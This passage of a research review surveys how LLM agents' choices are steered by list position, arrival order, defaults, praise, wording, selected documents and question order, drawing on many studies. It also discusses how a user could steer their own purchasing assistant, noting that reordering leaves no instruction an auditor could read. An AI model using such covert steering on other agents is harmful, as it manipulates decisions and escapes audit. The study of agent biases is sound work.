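Gemini 2.5 Pro's figure of −47.4 means that the model picked the first product about 26% of the time and the second about 74%.

Four of the 17 models showed a statistically significant order effect on ordinary pairs of products. Thirteen did when the two products had the same rating, and the same 13 did when the prices also matched. Twelve of the 13 favoured the product they viewed second. The other, GPT-4.1 Nano, chose the first product about 95% of the time regardless of ratings and prices.

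For most of these models, then, order worked as a tie-breaker. Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly preferred the better-rated product and, when ratings were equal, the cheaper one. Order had a large effect on its choices only when both rating and price were equal. Smaller models in a family often leaned more, as with the three GPT-5 models, but size doesn't fully explain the lean. Llama 4 Scout showed no significant lean on the matched pairs, while the much more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro showed a large one.

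The researchers also had 30 people make 50 choices each. People were 4 percentage points more likely to choose a product when they viewed it first, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that agents are more sensitive to order than people. The people saw only ordinary pairs, and most models showed no significant order effect on those pairs either.

*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found a bias in the opposite direction from ABxLab's. Its shopping agent chose the first option in 56.3% of 14,976 trials. The share rose to about 65% when the marketing cue that distinguished the products was worth less than 3% of the price to the agent. When the agent worked from images, it picked by position almost every time. In both experiments, position mattered more when the agent had less else to base its choice on.

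The experimenters set the order in both cases. A user could do the same by choosing which of two links to paste first.

### Place on a results page

Shops decide where each product appears on a page, and that decision can be worth a lot of money. In ACES, a mock online shop that randomises layout, prices and badges, researchers analysed between 3,756 and 3,953 choices from each of three 2025 models. If Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product 4.5% of the time in the bottom-right corner, moving it to the second or third column of the top row would make it about five times as likely to be chosen. Moving it to the top-left corner, where a person would start reading, would bring half that increase.

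Moving an item from the second row to the first compensated for roughly a doubling of its price with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, and for a price rise of about 17% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The bias persisted when the researchers replaced the page with a ranked list in plain text. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 then favoured the first position, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third. Users can control this order more easily, since they can rearrange a list before pasting it into a chat. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference.

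An agent can be biased in which listings it opens, in which one it picks, or in both. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) separated the two stages in 7,000 shopping sessions with five models and compared the results with field data on human shoppers. The agents searched more widely than people. They were less likely to open lower-ranked listings, but rank affected them less than it affected people. They were least likely to open listings in the middle, a pattern the human shoppers did not show.

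*CAVEAT* (2026) shows that opening more listings doesn't guarantee a good purchase. The study gave agents 20 shopping tasks and ran each one three times. In each task, it moved one inferior product from its normal place to a sponsored slot near the top of the search results, without changing the request, the catalogue or the product's details.

| Place of the inferior product | Agent opened its page | Agent bought it |
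|---|---|---|
| Normal place | 45 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Sponsored slot near the top | 60 of 60 | 48 of 60 |

Visibility alone can't explain this result, because the agents looked at the product 45 times in its normal place and turned it down every time. The researchers read 200 records of shopping sessions, including successful ones, and found that in failed sessions the agent had often compared only a few visible products before buying one that met the basic requirements. An early slot therefore seems to help a product because the agent compares it with fewer alternatives.

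The sponsored label is unlikely to be the cause, because in ACES the same kind of label made a product slightly less likely to sell when its position stayed the same.

This is much stronger evidence of steering than a tendency to favor one of two equal products. The agents bought something they consistently rejected when it was further down the page, so the outcome nearly fails the full-list test. The shop controlled the position here, but a user might produce a similar effect by mentioning a mediocre supplier first and asking the assistant to order as soon as it finds one that meets the specification.

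### The first offer to arrive

Sometimes options reach an agent one at a time. In the simulated market of *Magentic Marketplace*, customers' agents search a directory, exchange messages with businesses and receive priced proposals. The researchers tested directory order and proposal order separately, running each experiment five times.

In the directory test, three identical businesses differed only in their positions in the search results. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, favoured the business listed third, choosing it 57.1% of the time among restaurants and 66.7% among contractors.

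Arrival order had a far larger effect than list position. Agents chose the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and later proposals often received almost no selections. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first proposal every time. GPT-4.1 was the least extreme; among contractors, it chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

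List position barely affected Claude Sonnet 4.5's choices, but the model was quick to accept an offer. An agent sees every option in a list before it can act, whereas it can finish the job as soon as a proposal arrives. The researchers conclude that agents were taking the first acceptable offer without comparing it with others. If so, arrival order matters because agents decide to stop looking, and swapping two options within a single question would not reveal this.

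The researchers describe this as an advantage of speed over quality, but the published rates cover only order of arrival. They don't show how much better a late offer would have to be to win.

In this market, each business controlled how quickly it replied. A user who collects quotes has more control, because they can forward one quote, ask whether to accept it, and withhold the rest. This is the successive procedure from voting theory. An agent that accepts the first adequate offer favours whatever comes first, whereas a partly random agent that compares options in pairs favours whatever comes last. The user would need to know which kind of agent they have before deciding when to present the quote they want it to choose.

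### Which record an agent opens first

*The Default Trap* shows how closely agents that handle customer accounts also follow list order. The researchers chose 20 retail tasks and 20 airline tasks in which an agent had to look through a customer's orders or reservations, and showed each list in its original order and in reverse. They ran 2,160 trials across three models (gpt-5.6-luna, gpt-5.4-mini and gemini-3.8-flash), with and without instructions about which record to check first.

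With no such instruction, gpt-5.6-luna opened the retail order at the top of the original list in 96.7% of trials. When that order was moved to the bottom, the model never chose it and chose the new top entry instead. For the other two models, the rate fell from 68.3% to 5.0% and from 85.0% to 3.3%. On the airline tasks, the rates dropped by 63.3 to 98.3 percentage points.

These figures measure which record the agent read, not what it finally did for the customer. Each trial ended when the agent opened one of the records or stopped for some other reason. The researchers also picked tasks where the agent could read the two records in either order without changing anything in the accounts. An agent that goes on to read both may well reach the same decision whichever it reads first.

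The researchers ran 40 tasks to completion, in 1,080 runs, but they varied the instructions in these runs, not the order of the list. Telling the agent which record to check first changed the success rate by between −6.7 and +5.1 points on the retail and airline tasks. None of these changes was clearly different from zero, but the samples were too small to rule out effects that would matter in practice.

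A stated priority almost completely overrode the order of the list. When the instructions switched which record to check first, the agents' choice switched too in every trial for five of the six combinations of model and task. In the sixth, the effect was 96.7 points. These results were the same for the original and reversed lists. In a separate experiment on similar tasks, a single sentence stating the priority had an effect of 86.7 to 100 points.

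The company's software would normally set the order of such a list, while the user can state a priority. Stating a priority has a stronger effect than reordering the records, but it leaves an explicit instruction in the log that an auditor could read, and reordering does not. Reordering could affect a purchase if the agent stops once it finds something adequate, as the shopping agents in *CAVEAT* often did.

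### Long lists

Position can matter more in longer lists. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave models questions with one correct answer among 5, 10, 20, 40, 80 or 160 options. The tasks included medical diagnosis and finding the document that answers a question. Most of the models were small, open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Phi families. Accuracy fell as the lists grew, and wrong answers increasingly came from the early part of the list.

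To see why, the researchers kept the wrong options fixed and inserted the correct one at different points. With Llama 3.1 8B and 80 options, they first identified the wrong answer that the model rated highest. The later the correct answer appeared, the less probability the model gave it, and the more often the model still chose that wrong answer. This resembles an amendment vote in which the current winner becomes harder to beat with every round.

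The amount of text was not the main cause of the decline. Adding up to 7,520 tokens (several thousand words) of irrelevant material did not reproduce it, and on the document task accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly on average. The lean towards early options remained when the researchers numbered the list backwards, so the numbering did not cause it.

The model did become less confident as options were added. Its score for the correct answer fell sharply, while its scores for the strongest wrong answers stayed fairly stable. A long list can therefore turn a clear winner into a near-tie in the model's scores, and position had the most influence on near-ties in the shopping experiments.

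More options can also hurt customers in a market. *Magentic Marketplace* increased the number of search results from 3 to 100 and found that the value customers got from their purchases, minus the price, fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The paper suggests that agents may have contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted an early offer from one of them, but it didn't test this explanation directly.

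Other evidence suggests that long lists do not always produce much bias. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, showed 13 models a list of 48 song titles and asked them to pick four to assess. For each model, they ran 1,440 agents with different tastes and shuffled the titles for every agent. Without bias, each position would receive about 120 picks. For most models, picks were spread roughly evenly, and only Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini showed a modest preference for titles near the top.

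Hashemi and colleagues compared the agents with participants in Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose from 48 songs by unknown bands. The participants were much more biased than the agents and strongly favoured songs near the top of the list, probably because people tire of reading long lists. The comparison is only rough, because the participants listened to different songs and could sample as many as they liked.

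The song task differs from Lin and colleagues' task in ways that probably reduce position bias. It had no correct answer, each agent had favourite genres to guide it, and with four picks an agent could choose more than one good option. GPT-4o, GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-R1 spread their picks fairly evenly across the song list, but in ABxLab they favoured the second of two matched products by 18 to 44 points. Little position bias on one task may therefore not carry over to another.

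### Why the direction varies

Part of the bias comes from how language models are built. Models relate words to one another through a mechanism called attention. According to research reported by MIT News, adding layers of attention makes a model rely more on the earlier parts of its input. Designs that link each word more strongly to its neighbours can weaken this tendency. Training data can also add bias.

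In *Attention Basin*, Yi, Ling and colleagues found that models give the most attention to the first and last items in a sequence and neglect those in the middle. This is consistent with Wadi and Ma's observation that middle listings were neglected.

But attention doesn't predict choices reliably. On lists of 80 options, Lin and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B spread its attention fairly evenly, while Phi-4-mini attended more to later options. Both models still chose early options too often.

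A model might also pick the first option because it favors the label A. *When the Judge Acts* (2026) tested this with a Qwen model that chose the best image for each of 300 prompts. When the researchers replaced the letters with two-character codes unrelated to order, the model picked the first image 51.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for an unbiased judge. Its choice changed with the order of the images on 62.7% of the prompts, so the bias came from position, not the letters.

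The format of the task also affects which position an agent favours. GPT-4o mini favoured the second of two matched products by 50.5 points in ABxLab, but slightly preferred titles near the top of the song list. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the second and third columns on the ACES page, but the first position in the text version. One possible explanation is that an agent reading two tabs has just seen the second page when it decides, whereas a list shows it every option at once. Nobody has yet tested this by changing only the format across many models.

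A user therefore can't assume that first or last place will help, but they can easily test it by asking the agent to choose between two nearly identical options, in both orders, and counting how often it picks the first. Detecting a bias as strong as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, about 74 to 26, would take roughly 20 answers, while detecting one of 56 to 44, like the average in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, would take about 250. Even 250 is well below the 600 that a thorough search for a cycle among four suppliers could take, and the user could apply the result to other close choices in the same format.

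### Reasoning effort and newer models

Letting a model reason more may reduce position bias. Wadi and Ma found that position affected the final choice mainly when models used low reasoning effort, a setting that limits how much they reason before acting. In every model that penalized middle listings, higher effort reduced the penalty.

Research on multiple-choice exams points the other way. According to the news site NeuronFeed, researchers tested 13 combinations of model and reasoning method, and in 12 of them longer reasoning went with stronger position bias, with correlations of 0.11 to 0.41 after allowing for accuracy. This may be partly because models reason longest about the questions they find hardest, where they have the least information besides position to go on. But the site also reports that experiments in which the researchers cut the reasoning short support a causal link. Shopping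 may differ from exams, but a company still shouldn't assume that a higher effort setting will make its purchasing agent immune to the order of the quotes.

Most of the figures for final choices, including all those from ABxLab, ACES and *Magentic Marketplace*, come from models released in 2025 or earlier. The small open models that Lin and colleagues mainly used were also much less capable than the best systems of their time. The exact percentages are therefore unlikely to hold for current models. In ACES, newer model versions did better on simple tasks with one clearly superior product, but they still had strong position biases, which changed from one version to the next.

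Results for later models are mixed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed little position bias on the song list. The three models in *The Default Trap*, one of them a version of GPT-5.6, followed the order of an account list very closely when nobody told them where to start. The findings are compatible, because opening the top record first does no harm if the agent will read the others anyway. The purchases in *CAVEAT* show what can happen when an agent doesn't read the other options.

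## How wording, defaults and selection change agents' choices

Reordering a list doesn't change the facts the agent has about each option. An agenda setter can also reword the options, preselect one, or decide what the agent reads before it chooses. Behavioural scientists call such a change a nudge if it predictably steers people without removing any option or significantly changing their economic incentives.

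Nudges are harder to judge than list position because some carry useful information. An agent that favours a "best seller" may be drawing a sensible conclusion from other buyers' choices, so researchers need a way to tell a reasonable response from an excessive one.

### The basket game

Cherep et al. used a game in which they could calculate how much each nudge was worth. The player sees a table with baskets as columns and prizes as rows. The table shows each prize's value but hides how many of each prize a basket contains. The player can reveal cells, usually for 2 points each, and then picks a basket. The score is the total value of the prizes in that basket minus the points spent on reveals.

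An earlier version of *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) includes a table in which the five prizes are worth 1, 3, 8, 17 and 1 points. A sensible player starts with the 17-point row, because revealing it for all five baskets uses 10 points, less than one such prize is worth. Picking a basket at random earns 150 points on average, and the best strategy the researchers could calculate earns about 184.

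The researchers compared 14 models with people who had played the same game, using four nudges:

- **Default:** the player can accept or decline one basket at the start. It is always the basket with the most prizes, whatever those prizes are worth.
- **Suggestion:** the game recommends a random basket and reveals its largest number for free, either at the start or after the player has made a first choice.
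- **Highlighting:** cells in one randomly chosen row cost 1 point to reveal, and the others cost 3.
- **Computed nudge:** the game starts with six cells revealed. Three are random, and a model of human decision-making selects the other three to help the player as much as possible.

Suggestions and highlighting go beyond framing, because they also make some information free or cheaper.

| Response | People | Models that differed most |
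|---|---|---|
| Took the default basket | 88% | 100% for GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3 Mini |
| Took a basket suggested at the start | 35% | Significantly more often for eight models |
| Took a basket suggested later | 25% | 42% to 77% for many models, but 7% for o3 Mini |
| Started with the highlighted row when another was worth more | 57% | 83% to 100% for eight models |

The default had a large effect on people too, since they chose the same basket only 51% of the time when it wasn't the default. Accepting the default was also a good policy. People's average score rose from 161 to 175 points, and nearly all the models scored between 175 and 179, so a good score doesn't show whether a model checked the basket or would have accepted a bad one just as readily.

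Suggestions are a better test because the recommended basket is random, but accepting one can still make sense. In one example, the game shows that a basket holds eight prizes worth 19 points each, and those alone total 152 points, more than an average basket. In other games, the free cell shows a large number of a low-value prize, which is little evidence of the basket's value. With suggestions, most models scored between 137 and 166 points, compared with 171 to 174 for people, although several models also scored below people in games without suggestions.

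The timing of a suggestion also mattered. o3 Mini took early suggestions more often than people did and almost always refused late ones, though waiting didn't make a basket any worse. An agenda setter could use this by suggesting its preferred option before the agent commits to a choice.

The computed nudges tested whether models benefit from better information. People's scores rose from 163 points with six random cells to 175 with the computed selection, and GPT-5's rose from 172 to 180. GPT-4o Mini scored between 130 and 138 whichever cells it was shown, which is worse than picking at random, probably because it lost points by revealing far too many cells.

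Three of the stronger models, GPT-5, o3 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, did not differ significantly from people in their responses to defaults, suggestions or highlighting. The others were more sensitive than people, and telling them to reason step by step or showing them 12 games that people had played did not remove the difference. Letting a model reason for longer before each move helped more. GPT-5 accepted the default 99% of the time at its minimal reasoning setting. At its medium setting, which cost about 100 times as much to run, it accepted the default less often than people did. But Gemini 2.5 Pro followed unhelpful highlighting more often when it reasoned more.

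The researchers controlled every nudge, much as a web designer would. Cherep told Dolan (*AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*, 2026) that developers may be able to detect and remove malicious attacks, but that nudges will always exist because they are part of everyday decisions.

### Defaults and recommendations in online shops

More reasoning did not protect newer models from nudges in a simulated grocery shop. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) had 3,600 agents buy ingredients for a meal with friends, choosing one of two products in each of six categories. The agents ran on six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The shop either preselected one product in each pair, labelled one as having the highest customer satisfaction in its category, or did neither.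 The researchers varied which product they promoted, so an agent that ignored the nudge would choose the promoted product half the time.

| Nudge | No reasoning | High reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 49% |
| Preselected product | 92% | 86% |
| "Highest customer satisfaction" | 96% | 98% |

Halimeh and colleagues argue that reasoning can counteract a default, which works by offering the easiest path, but strengthens a satisfaction claim by encouraging the agent to take it into account. The results fit this account, though the increase for satisfaction claims is small because the starting rate of 96% left little room for one. Reasoning weakened defaults mainly in each company's flagship model and strengthened satisfaction claims mainly in the smaller models.

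These agents probably followed defaults so often because they had little reason not to. The user had stated no preferences, and each product had only a picture and a brief description. In the basket game, by contrast, a player who declined the default could look for a better basket.

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* shows how much this matters. In its ABxLab experiments, the researchers added a sentence under one product's title, such as a claim that it was a best seller. The table shows how many percentage points this added to the product's chance of being chosen, averaged over ten such sentences:

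| Chooser | Ordinary pairs | Same rating | Same rating and price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.2 | 43.8 | 55.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.2 | 36.8 | 55.8 |
| GPT-4o | 30.7 | 34.4 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 | 13.4 | 21.7 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 7.7 | 18.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.1 | 6.2 | 8.7 |
| People | 9.9 | Not tested | Not tested |

GPT-5 responded to the added sentence four times as strongly when ratings and prices matched as it did on ordinary pairs. Only the ordinary pairs allow a fair comparison with people. On those pairs, eight of the 17 models responded to the sentence more strongly than people did, and nine less strongly. The paper's broader conclusion that agents are more sensitive than people is also based on the finding that agents responded much more strongly than people to ratings, prices and order.

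The most effective sentence was the claim that the product was the top pick of Wirecutter, a product-review site. The second most effective was "Buy 1 Get 1 Free", which improves the offer as well as the description. Averaging such sentences with pure praise therefore overstates the effect of wording alone.

A stated preference had more influence than any of these sentences. When the researchers told six of the models that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, an expert endorsement had almost no effect. When told that the user valued them highly, the models chose the endorsed product almost every time and largely ignored price and ratings. A user can easily state such a preference, though it will appear in the log.

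### Putting a price on a sentence

*A Cue's Hidden Price* measures a cue's strength by raising the promoted product's price until the agent chooses it only half the time. The extra cost at that point is the cue's price-equivalent. This allows a comparison between two cues that both make the agent pick the promoted product nearly every time, when selection rates can't show which is stronger.

Suppose two pairs of headphones have the same specifications and cost $100, but one listing adds "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." The agent nearly always picks that pair. When the researchers raise its price in steps, the agent chooses it 60% of the time at $118 and 20% of the time at $126. A straight line between those two points crosses 50% at $120, so the added sentence has a price-equivalent of $20, or 20% of the original price.

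In the real experiments, agents chose the product with the cue at least 95% of the time for each of six cues when prices were equal, but the price difference each cue could offset, its price-equivalent, ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. On a $100 product, the weakest of these sentences could offset less than $2 and the strongest more than $21.

Some of that premium may be a sensible response to evidence of popularity. Another comparison isolates the effect of wording by presenting the same fact in two ways. One listing had a sentence stating that nine out of ten buyers keep the product, and the other had a sentence stating that one in ten returns it. The first version had one of the largest price-equivalents in the study.

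A price-equivalent also depends on how strongly price affects the model's choices. If price has little effect, even a weak cue will offset a large price increase, so the researchers advise against ranking models by this figure alone.

Sellers normally write these sentences, and they can tailor them to agents without making the page worse for human shoppers. Frey and Ethayarajh call this mecha-nudging in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*. A user who describes suppliers to an assistant can just as easily choose between "delivers on time 90% of the time" and "is late 10% of the time".

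### Praise for a tool that can't do the job

*Advertising to Agents* tested whether praise could lead an agent to choose a tool unfit for its task. Two small models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, received a request and two tool descriptions, and had to call one of the tools. The researcher used up to four kinds of praise: a superlative such as "world-class", a claim of popularity, an endorsement and a promise of delighted users.

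When both tools could do the job, using all four kinds together raised a tool's chance of being selected by 44 percentage points with nano and 43 with mini. A single superlative worked about as well as a checkable fact, such as the resolution of a weather forecast.

Praise could also outweigh list order. Nano chose a praised tool in second place 98% of the time, compared with 76% for an unpraised tool in first place. For mini, the figures were 82% and 86%, so praise and first place helped a tool about equally.

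Neither model ever chose a tool that didn't cover the required region or language, however much praise it had. Numerical limits gave less protection. The table shows how often nano chose a tool whose limit was too low for the task:

| Task | Limit of the unsuitable tool | Limit of the suitable tool | Without praise | With all four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handle a 300 MB file | 5 MB | 2 GB | 50% | 80% |
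| Find 15 sources | 5 results | 20 results | 8% | 68% |
| Book a meeting for 40 people | 5 people | 100 people | 5% | 35% |
| Email 120 people | 3 people | 500 people | 0% | 20% |

The errors were most common where the comparison took an extra step, such as converting gigabytes to megabytes, or where the shortfall was small. Mini was more reliable. Among the tasks it attempted, it had trouble only with the search for sources, where it chose the unsuitable tool 43% of the time with praise.

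These choices fail the full-list test even without a sequence of questions, because the agent could see both limits and still chose a tool that couldn't do the job. Showing the limits in labelled fields and removing the praise raised nano's share of correct choices on these four tasks from 49% to 88%. With ordinary prose and no praise, the share was already 84%, so the fields helped mainly by making praise less distracting.

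Larger models may be less swayed by praise. In an exploratory test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 barely responded to any single kind of praise. But it preferred a longer, sales-heavy description to a neutral one 68% of the time, and it sometimes chose a praised tool with the wrong coverage.

### Choosing what the agent reads

A setter can influence an agent's decision by choosing which documents it reads, even if every description is accurate. *Adversarial Feeds Steer LLM Agent Decisions Against Their Defaults* (Usman, 2026) tested this by having agents scroll through ten rounds of ordinary posts before making a decision, in the first version of the study on office and remote work. Across 2,785 trials with four open models, a one-sided selection of posts raised the share of agents making the favoured decision from 5% to 100% in the clearest cases.

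This kind of selection changed a model's decision only when the model had been uncertain. It could not overturn a decision the model already favoured, and one frontier model kept its original choice throughout. Some of the decisions had security consequences, such as whether to remove an approval step before new software goes live.

In the revised version, Usman found that selection, not order, caused the shift, and that selecting a few documents can be enough. He asked models to choose among office-centred, hybrid and remote-centred policies, counting each move along that scale as one step. On the main policy question, the choice made by Granite 4, an open model, moved by one full step depending on which side's 45 documents it read, and by 0.95 of a step with only five documents from each side. Across three new models and six decisions, the effect of five documents predicted the effect of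 45 well, but a warning test based on five documents missed four of the 13 sizeable effects.

Usman's first version reported that two simple defences applied to the feed partly reduced its influence. The revised version examined two ways of protecting an agent that receives a fixed set of documents:

- **A warning:** the agent learned that an untrusted system had chosen the documents and might have overrepresented one view. Across seven models, this reduced the effect by an average of only 0.025 of a step, which could easily be chance.
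- **A balanced selection:** the agent received documents from both sides. This removes the one-sidedness by design, but decisions still moved by an average of 0.12 to 0.48 of a step, depending on the model, compared with decisions made without any documents.

Even a balanced file can therefore influence an agent's choice, by making a compromise look more reasonable than it would if the agent had read nothing.

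The revised version also tested three of OpenAI's Codex agents. None of their 18 responses to the full set of documents was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and the largest was 0.4 of a step. The agents still responded measurably to some five-document sets, so they were more resistant than the open models but not necessarily immune.

### What a user could do in a conversation

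Users have the most direct control over the wording of the question itself. *A Cue's Hidden Price* cites an experiment in which GPT-4 admitted 37.5% of fictional applicants when the prompt asked about admitting them and 78.0% when it asked about rejecting them. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the result suggests that "Should we rule out supplier D?" and "Should we choose supplier D?" could lead to different decisions about the same facts.

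Most of the other methods also have a conversational equivalent, though these experiments did not test users who tried to steer their own agents:

| Method | Who would normally control it | What a user could do | When the agent has clear grounds to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Shop or web designer | "I'll order from D unless you object" | Stronger reasoning models can decline, but people also accept most defaults |
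| Praise or endorsement | Seller or reviewer | Describe D as the industry favourite | Fails against an obvious mismatch, but can survive a numerical one |
| Positive wording of a fact | Seller | Give D's success rate and its rivals' failure rates | Can offset a limited price difference |
| Cheaper information | Platform | Paste in D's details and leave the agent to look up the rest | Many models still start with the easy information when other facts matter more |
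| Selected reading | Search engine or feed | Upload only documents that favour D | Has little effect on a firm existing preference |

An agent may also give more weight to a user's praise than to a seller's, because the user is the person it works for. Evidence on advice suggests that conversation is an effective way to influence agents. *Under the Influence* (2026) gave agents an adviser while they worked on tasks such as navigating websites and merging code. Without advice, the agents' average success rates ranged from 67% to 74%, so lack of skill doesn't fully explain why deliberately bad advice significantly lowered their performance.

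Stepwise questions could make these methods more effective by hiding the agent's best grounds for a decision. A is better than D on every criterion, so if the purchasing assistant sees both, it has a strong reason to choose A even when D is described favourably. If the user has already eliminated A, the choice between C and D depends on how the assistant weighs quality against price and speed. That choice is closer, so a favourable description of D is more likely to decide it.

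## How earlier requests change later answers

Carry-over effects let a user change an agent's answer without changing the request. They are possible because a chat model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. A cold request, made in a fresh conversation, shows what the answer would have been without the earlier messages.

Ordering requests is the most accessible way for a user to steer an agent, because the user writes every request in a chat and decides which comes first. The user's influence depends on how much earlier turns change later answers and whether the user can predict the direction of the change.

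### Asking two questions in either order

Pollsters have long known that the order of questions affects people's answers. In September 1997, Gallup asked Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Half the sample heard about Clinton first and half about Gore first. The table shows how many said yes:

| | Asked about first | Asked about second |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 50% | 57% |
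| Gore | 68% | 60% |

The two men were 18 points apart when each came first and only 3 points apart when each came second.

Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, draws attention to something that did not change. Some people called one man honest and the other dishonest. They made up 22.1% of the sample in one order and 22.5% in the other, although opinions of each man had shifted by 7 or 8 points. This regularity is the QQ equality, short for "quantum question", because psychologists derived it from a model that borrows its probability rules from quantum physics. For two yes-or-no questions A and B, it requires that

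P(answers differ, A asked first) = P(answers differ, B asked first)

Earlier researchers found that this held closely in 72 sets of data, mostly from national surveys.

People can produce this pattern without any quantum process in their minds. Suppose 50% of people say yes to question A when it comes first, and 70% say yes to question B when it comes first. On the second question, one person in five repeats their first answer, and everyone else answers as if it were the only question. Asking A first then lowers the yes vote on B from 70% to 66%, and asking B first raises the yes vote on A from 50% to 54%. In both orders, 40% of people give two different answers, so the equality holds exactly. It would fail if people repeated a yes more often than a no. The equality therefore tests whether earlier yes and no answers influence later answers equally, and an agent can pass this test even if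 the order of questions changes its answers.

Kang applied the test to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model, using 18 pairs of questions, ten of them from real surveys. A single model has no population to poll, so Kang used the probability the model assigned to each answer. For each pair, Kang put each possible answer to the first question in the conversation, measured the probabilities of the answers to the second, and then repeated this with the questions in the opposite order. The results violated the equality by more than 2 percentage points on 13 of the 18 pairs.

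These verdicts reveal little about how the model reached its answers, because it almost always strongly favored one answer. On 17 of the 18 pairs, it gave one answer a probability above 99% at most of the points where Kang measured it, a pattern Kang calls saturation. The model answered like a single confident respondent rather than a group of people whose opinions differ, as in a poll. When Kang retested eight pairs and told the model to answer as a survey respondent, seven remained saturated. Swapping the answer labels also changed the verdict on four of the 13 pairs that used the letters A and B.

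One of the pairs that passed shows why an auditor shouldn't rely on the equality alone. In one order, the model answered yes to both questions with 39% probability and no to both with 61%. In the other order, it always answered no to both. The two answers matched in both orders, so the pair met the equality exactly, even though changing the order shifted the probability of a yes to each question by 39 percentage points. Most of that shift came from one of the two ways of assigning the letters.

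Saturation is a problem for the audit but could help someone trying to steer the model. When the order of questions changes the answer of a nearly certain model, it can reverse that answer completely. On one of the new pairs Kang wrote, asking a question second instead of first raised the probability of a yes by 99 percentage points, and a user who found such a pair could rely on the effect. They would have to search for one, though, because on three other pairs the order changed the probabilities for the two answers by less than one point in total.

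### How a model's own answer affects the next one

Reversing the order of two questions changes both the question the model has already seen and the answer it has already given. Marcus Armstrong's *Written Once, Read Differently* separates the effects of these changes by switching only the model's first reply. The experiment covered 22 open models and 3,600 ordered pairs of questions about 120 subjects. One pair was whether chess is a sport and whether it is mainly a hobby.

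In 21 of the 22 models, switching the first answer changed the probability of a yes to the second question by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points. In the other model, the tiny Qwen3-0.6B, the average change was 71 points.

A first yes often made a second yes less likely. It made a second yes more likely on 19% of pairs in Llama 3.1 8B, 36% in the 70-billion-parameter version, 56% in Gemma 2 9B and 100% in Qwen3-0.6B. Some of the reversals make sense, since calling chess a sport is a reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby.

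Training also affects how earlier requests change later answers. Armstrong compared three models before and after instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests. He pushed each model's internal state towards the state that follows a yes, and measured the share of questions on which the answer then moved towards no. That share was 0% to 21% before tuning and 14% to 49% afterwards.

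The system prompt, the standing instructions a business gives the model, can also reverse the effect. In Kang's audit of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a first yes made a second yes more likely on 12% of pairs when the prompt was to answer as a survey respondent, and on 81% when it was to be a helpful assistant. A sequence of questions that works in one product could therefore have the opposite effect in another built on the same model, and users seldom see the system prompt.

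Armstrong also traced the effect inside the models. A language model represents the text it has read as long lists of numbers. Subtracting the numbers that follow a no from those that follow a yes gives a direction, which was much the same whether the question was about food, animals or politicians. Removing this direction left at most 17% of the effect in any model, while removing a random direction left most of it.

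A model also has to carry the earlier answer forward to the new question, which it does through attention heads, the components that pass information from earlier words to later ones. Armstrong copied the output of the ten heads that seemed most involved from the "yes" conversation into the "no" conversation. Copying ten heads chosen at random reproduced at most 10% of the effect in any model. Copying the selected heads reproduced the whole effect in the three smallest instruction-tuned models, but only 28% to 40% of it in the models with 70 to 72 billion parameters. Developers of large models therefore can't expect to remove carry-over by switching off a handful of heads.

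Removing the direction itself works better but can damage other answers. With a refinement that protected the first word of the text, removal barely affected general ability in most models. But in two of the Qwen3 models it reversed 34% and 40% of the answers to questions asked on their own, so the direction must also help those models answer yes or no.

The direction of the effect depended mostly on the second question. The size of the shift did not depend predictably on how strongly the first answer registered inside the model. A user would therefore gain more from finding out whether the question they care about is sensitive to earlier answers than from perfecting the one before it. Armstrong inserted the first answers, whereas a user's model would produce its own, and those may have a different effect.

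### Sticking with a failing choice

Suppose the purchasing assistant chose supplier D last year and D has delivered late ever since. A person might place another order to justify the first one. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment, and economists call it the sunk-cost fallacy. If AI agents did the same, a user who got the assistant to place one small order with D could expect it to place more.

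Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, tested OpenAI's o4-mini on a classic investment task. The model played a financial executive who gave $10 million to one of a company's two divisions. It then learned how that division had performed over the next five years and split another $20 million between the two. In half of the trials, a predecessor had made the first investment. The table shows how much of the $20 million went to the division that had received the original money:

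| Who made the first investment | Division did badly | Division did well |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

People in the original experiment were most likely to keep funding a failing division when they had chosen it themselves. The model cut the division's funding whether or not it had chosen the division, and cut it slightly more when it had. In another 500 trials, the model acted as an adviser to an executive who proposed putting more money into a failing division, and it never agreed.

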